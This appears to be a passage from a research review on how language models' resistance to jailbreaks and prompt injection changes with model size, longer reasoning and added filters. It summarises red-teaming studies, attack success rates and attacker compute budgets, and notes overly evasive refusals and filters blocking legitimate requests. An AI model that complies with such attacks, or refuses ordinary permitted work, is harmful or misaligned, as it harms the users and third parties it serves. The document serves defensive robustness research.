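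An attacker with a fixed amount of compute cares about the absolute amount needed for the working attack that uses the least. Suppose the attacker can use 30 trillion FLOPs per request and wants to succeed half the time. By the published totals, GCG and PAIR stay within this limit only on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but templates stay within it on all three models, so switching to the largest would not stop this attacker.

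When an attacker's compute is growing, the rate at which the compute needed for an attack rises with model size matters more than the amount needed today. If the attacker's compute doubles every year and the compute for an attack grows as N^1.1, a defender who relies on size alone needs a model about 1.9 times larger each year to keep up. With an exponent of 0.4, close to the estimate for templates, the model must grow almost sixfold each year. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because the judge's fixed compute makes the compute for an attack appear to grow more slowly than it does.

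## Do chat and reasoning models become more robust as they scale?

Recent chat models usually resist instructions hidden in documents and web pages better than the models they replaced. But developers change so much between releases that we can't tell how much of this improvement comes from scale. Comparisons of different-sized models from the same family give conflicting results. Some of the clearest gains from extra compute have come from letting a model reason longer before it answers.

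A classifier only has to pick the right label, but a chat model has to refuse harmful requests, however the user words them, and still help with everything else. An attack that gets it to comply with a harmful request is called a jailbreak. Some models work as agents, which read emails or web pages and take actions for a user. They also have to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider has planted in the material they read.

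### Early comparisons of model size

Developers look for these weaknesses by red teaming, which means having people or programs attack a model to find its failures. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from chat models built by the AI company Anthropic. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

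- a plain language model
- the same model prompted with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from a scoring model

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts. The RLHF models' worst replies became less harmful as size increased, while the other three versions showed no trend.

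This is weaker evidence for a benefit of size than it seems. Ganguli and colleagues measured harm with the same kind of scoring model that they had used to train the RLHF models, and they had trained the larger RLHF models with larger scoring models. The larger models may partly have learned to earn better scores. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings were noisy. Three reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed with the crowdworkers and each other about which attacks had succeeded.

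The versions that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at every size. Their scores barely changed with size, and the RLHF model matched them only at the largest size, 52 billion parameters. However, they often avoided harm by giving evasive answers, which are less useful to ordinary users.

*HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. GCG, the gradient-based attack that Howe and colleagues used on the Pythia classifiers, succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% of the time against the 13-billion-parameter version. It succeeded only 5.9% of the time against a different 7-billion-parameter model that the *HarmBench* researchers had adversarially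 trained on GCG attacks.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ganguli and colleagues applied the same safety methods at every size, while *HarmBench* tested finished models from different developers. Size may improve robustness only when safety training grows with the model.

Other results are just as mixed. Canale surveyed reported trends for jailbreaks and found one kind of attack that takes less effort on larger models. Most comparisons in the survey cover only two to five model sizes within one family.

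### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

An attack on a chat model can fail because the model refuses or because it isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack gets a small model to attempt 60% of harmful requests, but only half of its attempts are useful. The same attack gets a larger model to attempt 40%, and 90% of those attempts are useful. If we count only useful answers, the attack succeeds 30% of the time on the small model and 36% on the large one, even though the large model refuses more often.

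*HarmBench* therefore counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the result is wrong. The one exception is requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where an attack counts only if the text appears in the output. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller models could not recite the text.

The amount of safety training also varies. In the Qwen2.5 refusal task, for example, accuracy before any attack rose steeply with size. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that jailbreak success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their general ability would predict, apparently because of heavy safety tuning. The researchers note that compute spent on safety training would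 better measure a model's defenses, but developers don't publish it.

A developer can also raise the refusal rate by making the model more cautious overall, so a refusal rate means little without a matching figure for legitimate requests. Anthropic reported both figures for Claude Mythos 5, the newest model in the table, in its June 2026 system card, which describes the company's tests of the model. The coding test has 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive security tasks, each run ten times. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks.

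| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate security tasks completed | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 81.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious coding requests than Opus 4.8 but completed more of the legitimate tasks. Both models average about 95% across the two scores, so Mythos 5 seems to be less cautious rather than worse at telling the requests apart. The 5-point drop in refusals is about three of the 61 requests.

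Refusal rates fell in some later models and rose in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused many more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6, but also more legitimate ones.

These tests use a fixed list of requests, and no attacker adapts to the model's answers. They show which requests a model refuses, but not how hard it is to get the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

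### Letting a model reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them use more or less compute on these steps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the test tasks, which included:

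- math problems in which the attacker controlled part of the prompt and wanted a particular wrong answer
- questions about a web page that contained planted instructions to output a set word
- attempts to make the model break clearly defined rules
- requests for help with harmful activities

They also tested a version of o1 that could classify images.

On tasks with a clear right answer, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate often fell toward zero, and on the web-page task it reached zero in most settings. In some math tests, the success rate rose before it fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also generally improves performance on ordinary inputs, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers their accuracy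 on such inputs.

Longer reasoning did little against an automated attacker seeking harmful information, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies. The attacker often found a related question that the model could reasonably answer, but the grader still counted the answer as a success. When the models reasoned for longer, the same attacker did worse on the math problems, and the models did better against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. Both results support this explanation.

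Human attackers also had more trouble. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful attacks at each level. The researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
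| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each level had only 20 successes, so the differences among the middle three levels could easily be due to chance. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is more convincing, since attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest. But if every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time at the highest level, compared with 99% at the lowest.

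#### Results on open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the highest limit, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35% at the lowest. It also avoided revealing a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed, as with the OpenAI models.

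QwQ's failure rate on planted instructions fell from 65% to 25% as the token limit rose 160-fold. If the rate followed a power law between these two points, the exponent would be about 0.19, so halving the failure rate would take about 40 times as much reasoning. Every request, including harmless ones, also needs this extra compute, whereas adversarial training happens only once.

Part of the gain depends on clear instructions. The prompts in the planted-instruction test told the models not to follow instructions in the document, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply that rule.

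*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, because a model can apply a safety rule to an attacked input only if it still recognizes what the input contains. Less robust models began to benefit from extra compute when the researchers reduced the size of the changes an attacker could make to an image. This suggests that longer reasoning works best when combined with adversarial training. The paper also reports that the benefit Zaremba and colleagues found fades when attackers can use gradients or images, though extra compute can still help.

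#### When attackers can read the reasoning

Many open models and some commercial services show their reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained the secret, the planted instruction or harmful content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

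Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something it should withhold. If each token has at least a probability p of doing so, whatever came before it, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains at least one such token is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The harm from such a token depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. Repeating a planted instruction there may be harmless unless the model also acts on it, for example by using a tool while it reasons. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove that risk.

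This can also happen in deployed models. In a small number of child safety tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the visible summaries of the model's reasoning contained sensitive content that the final answer had correctly left out.

### Prompt injection across model generations

The largest comparison across developers comes from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal the attack.

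Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. General capability was only weakly correlated with robustness. Gemini was highly capable and one of only three models tested with reasoning turned on, so neither capability nor reasoning guaranteed robustness.

These rates include attempts by beginners, and participants chose which models to attack. The participants also knew the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers often wouldn't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore see their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But a success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

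The table shows results for several Claude models by number of attempts allowed. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
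| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general prompt injection | 15 | 5.5% |
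| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general prompt injection | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, 0.5% per attempt, but a set of strong attacks succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If each of those attempts had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that rate would have been 99%. The model must therefore have resisted some attack goals much more reliably than others, which a single average doesn't show.

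Attack success also depended on the setting. With 200 attempts and no added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment but succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. That difference is far larger than the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but zero failures in 129 independent tests would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported.

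We can't treat the drop from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts to 2.0% for Opus 5 at fifteen as a single trend. Anthropic listed Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark in the Opus 4.5 system card, while the Opus 5 result comes from a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are compared on the same test with the same number of attempts.

### Robust models and added filters

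Developers of commercial chatbots often add classifiers that screen requests and replies, so a product can become safer without any change to the model. In the graphical-interface test, the added safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% when attackers had 200 tries.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two products that use the same model. Fable 5.1 is available to the public with stricter safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so tests of the two products could give different results even though the model's size and training are identical. For the previous generation, Anthropic ran its agent tests only on Mythos 5, because Fable 5's filters could have stopped a request before it reached the model.

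Filters also block legitimate requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. A fair comparison should therefore report attack success and blocked legitimate requests both for the model alone and for the complete product.

### Why model generations don't give a scaling law

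Leading developers rarely publish the size or training compute of their models, so outsiders can usually plot robustness only against release date. Any trend in such a plot combines the effects of scale with those of better safety training, new data and longer reasoning.

The tests also change. For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the coding test and warned that the results might differ slightly from earlier ones. Attackers learn from each generation of models, which makes old sets of attacks less useful. Dziemian and colleagues also shared successful attacks from the competition with the models' developers. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a later model may then score better on similar attacks without being more robust to new ones.

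A controlled study would train one family of models at six or more sizes. It would vary the amount of safety training separately at each size, with several random seeds to average out chance differences. As Canale argues, it would also need a fixed safety target and the same training method throughout. For each model, the researchers should measure:

- how often it completes harmless tasks and refuses harmful requests before any attack
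- how well a version without safety training can carry out the harmful tasks, to separate ability from refusal
- attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the attacker's compute
- the same results at several reasoning lengths, with and without filters

The attacker should adapt to each model separately. Otherwise, attacks developed on one model could make the others look more robust than they are.

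The study would also need many more scenarios than most current tests. Reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent scenarios per model, around ten times as many as the Gray Swan competition had.

Developers could contribute without revealing how large their models are, because a scaling exponent depends only on ratios. They would only need to publish relative figures, such as one model using ten times the training compute of another. Researchers could also start with open models, for example by extending Canale's Qwen2.5 experiment to jailbreaks and prompt injections.
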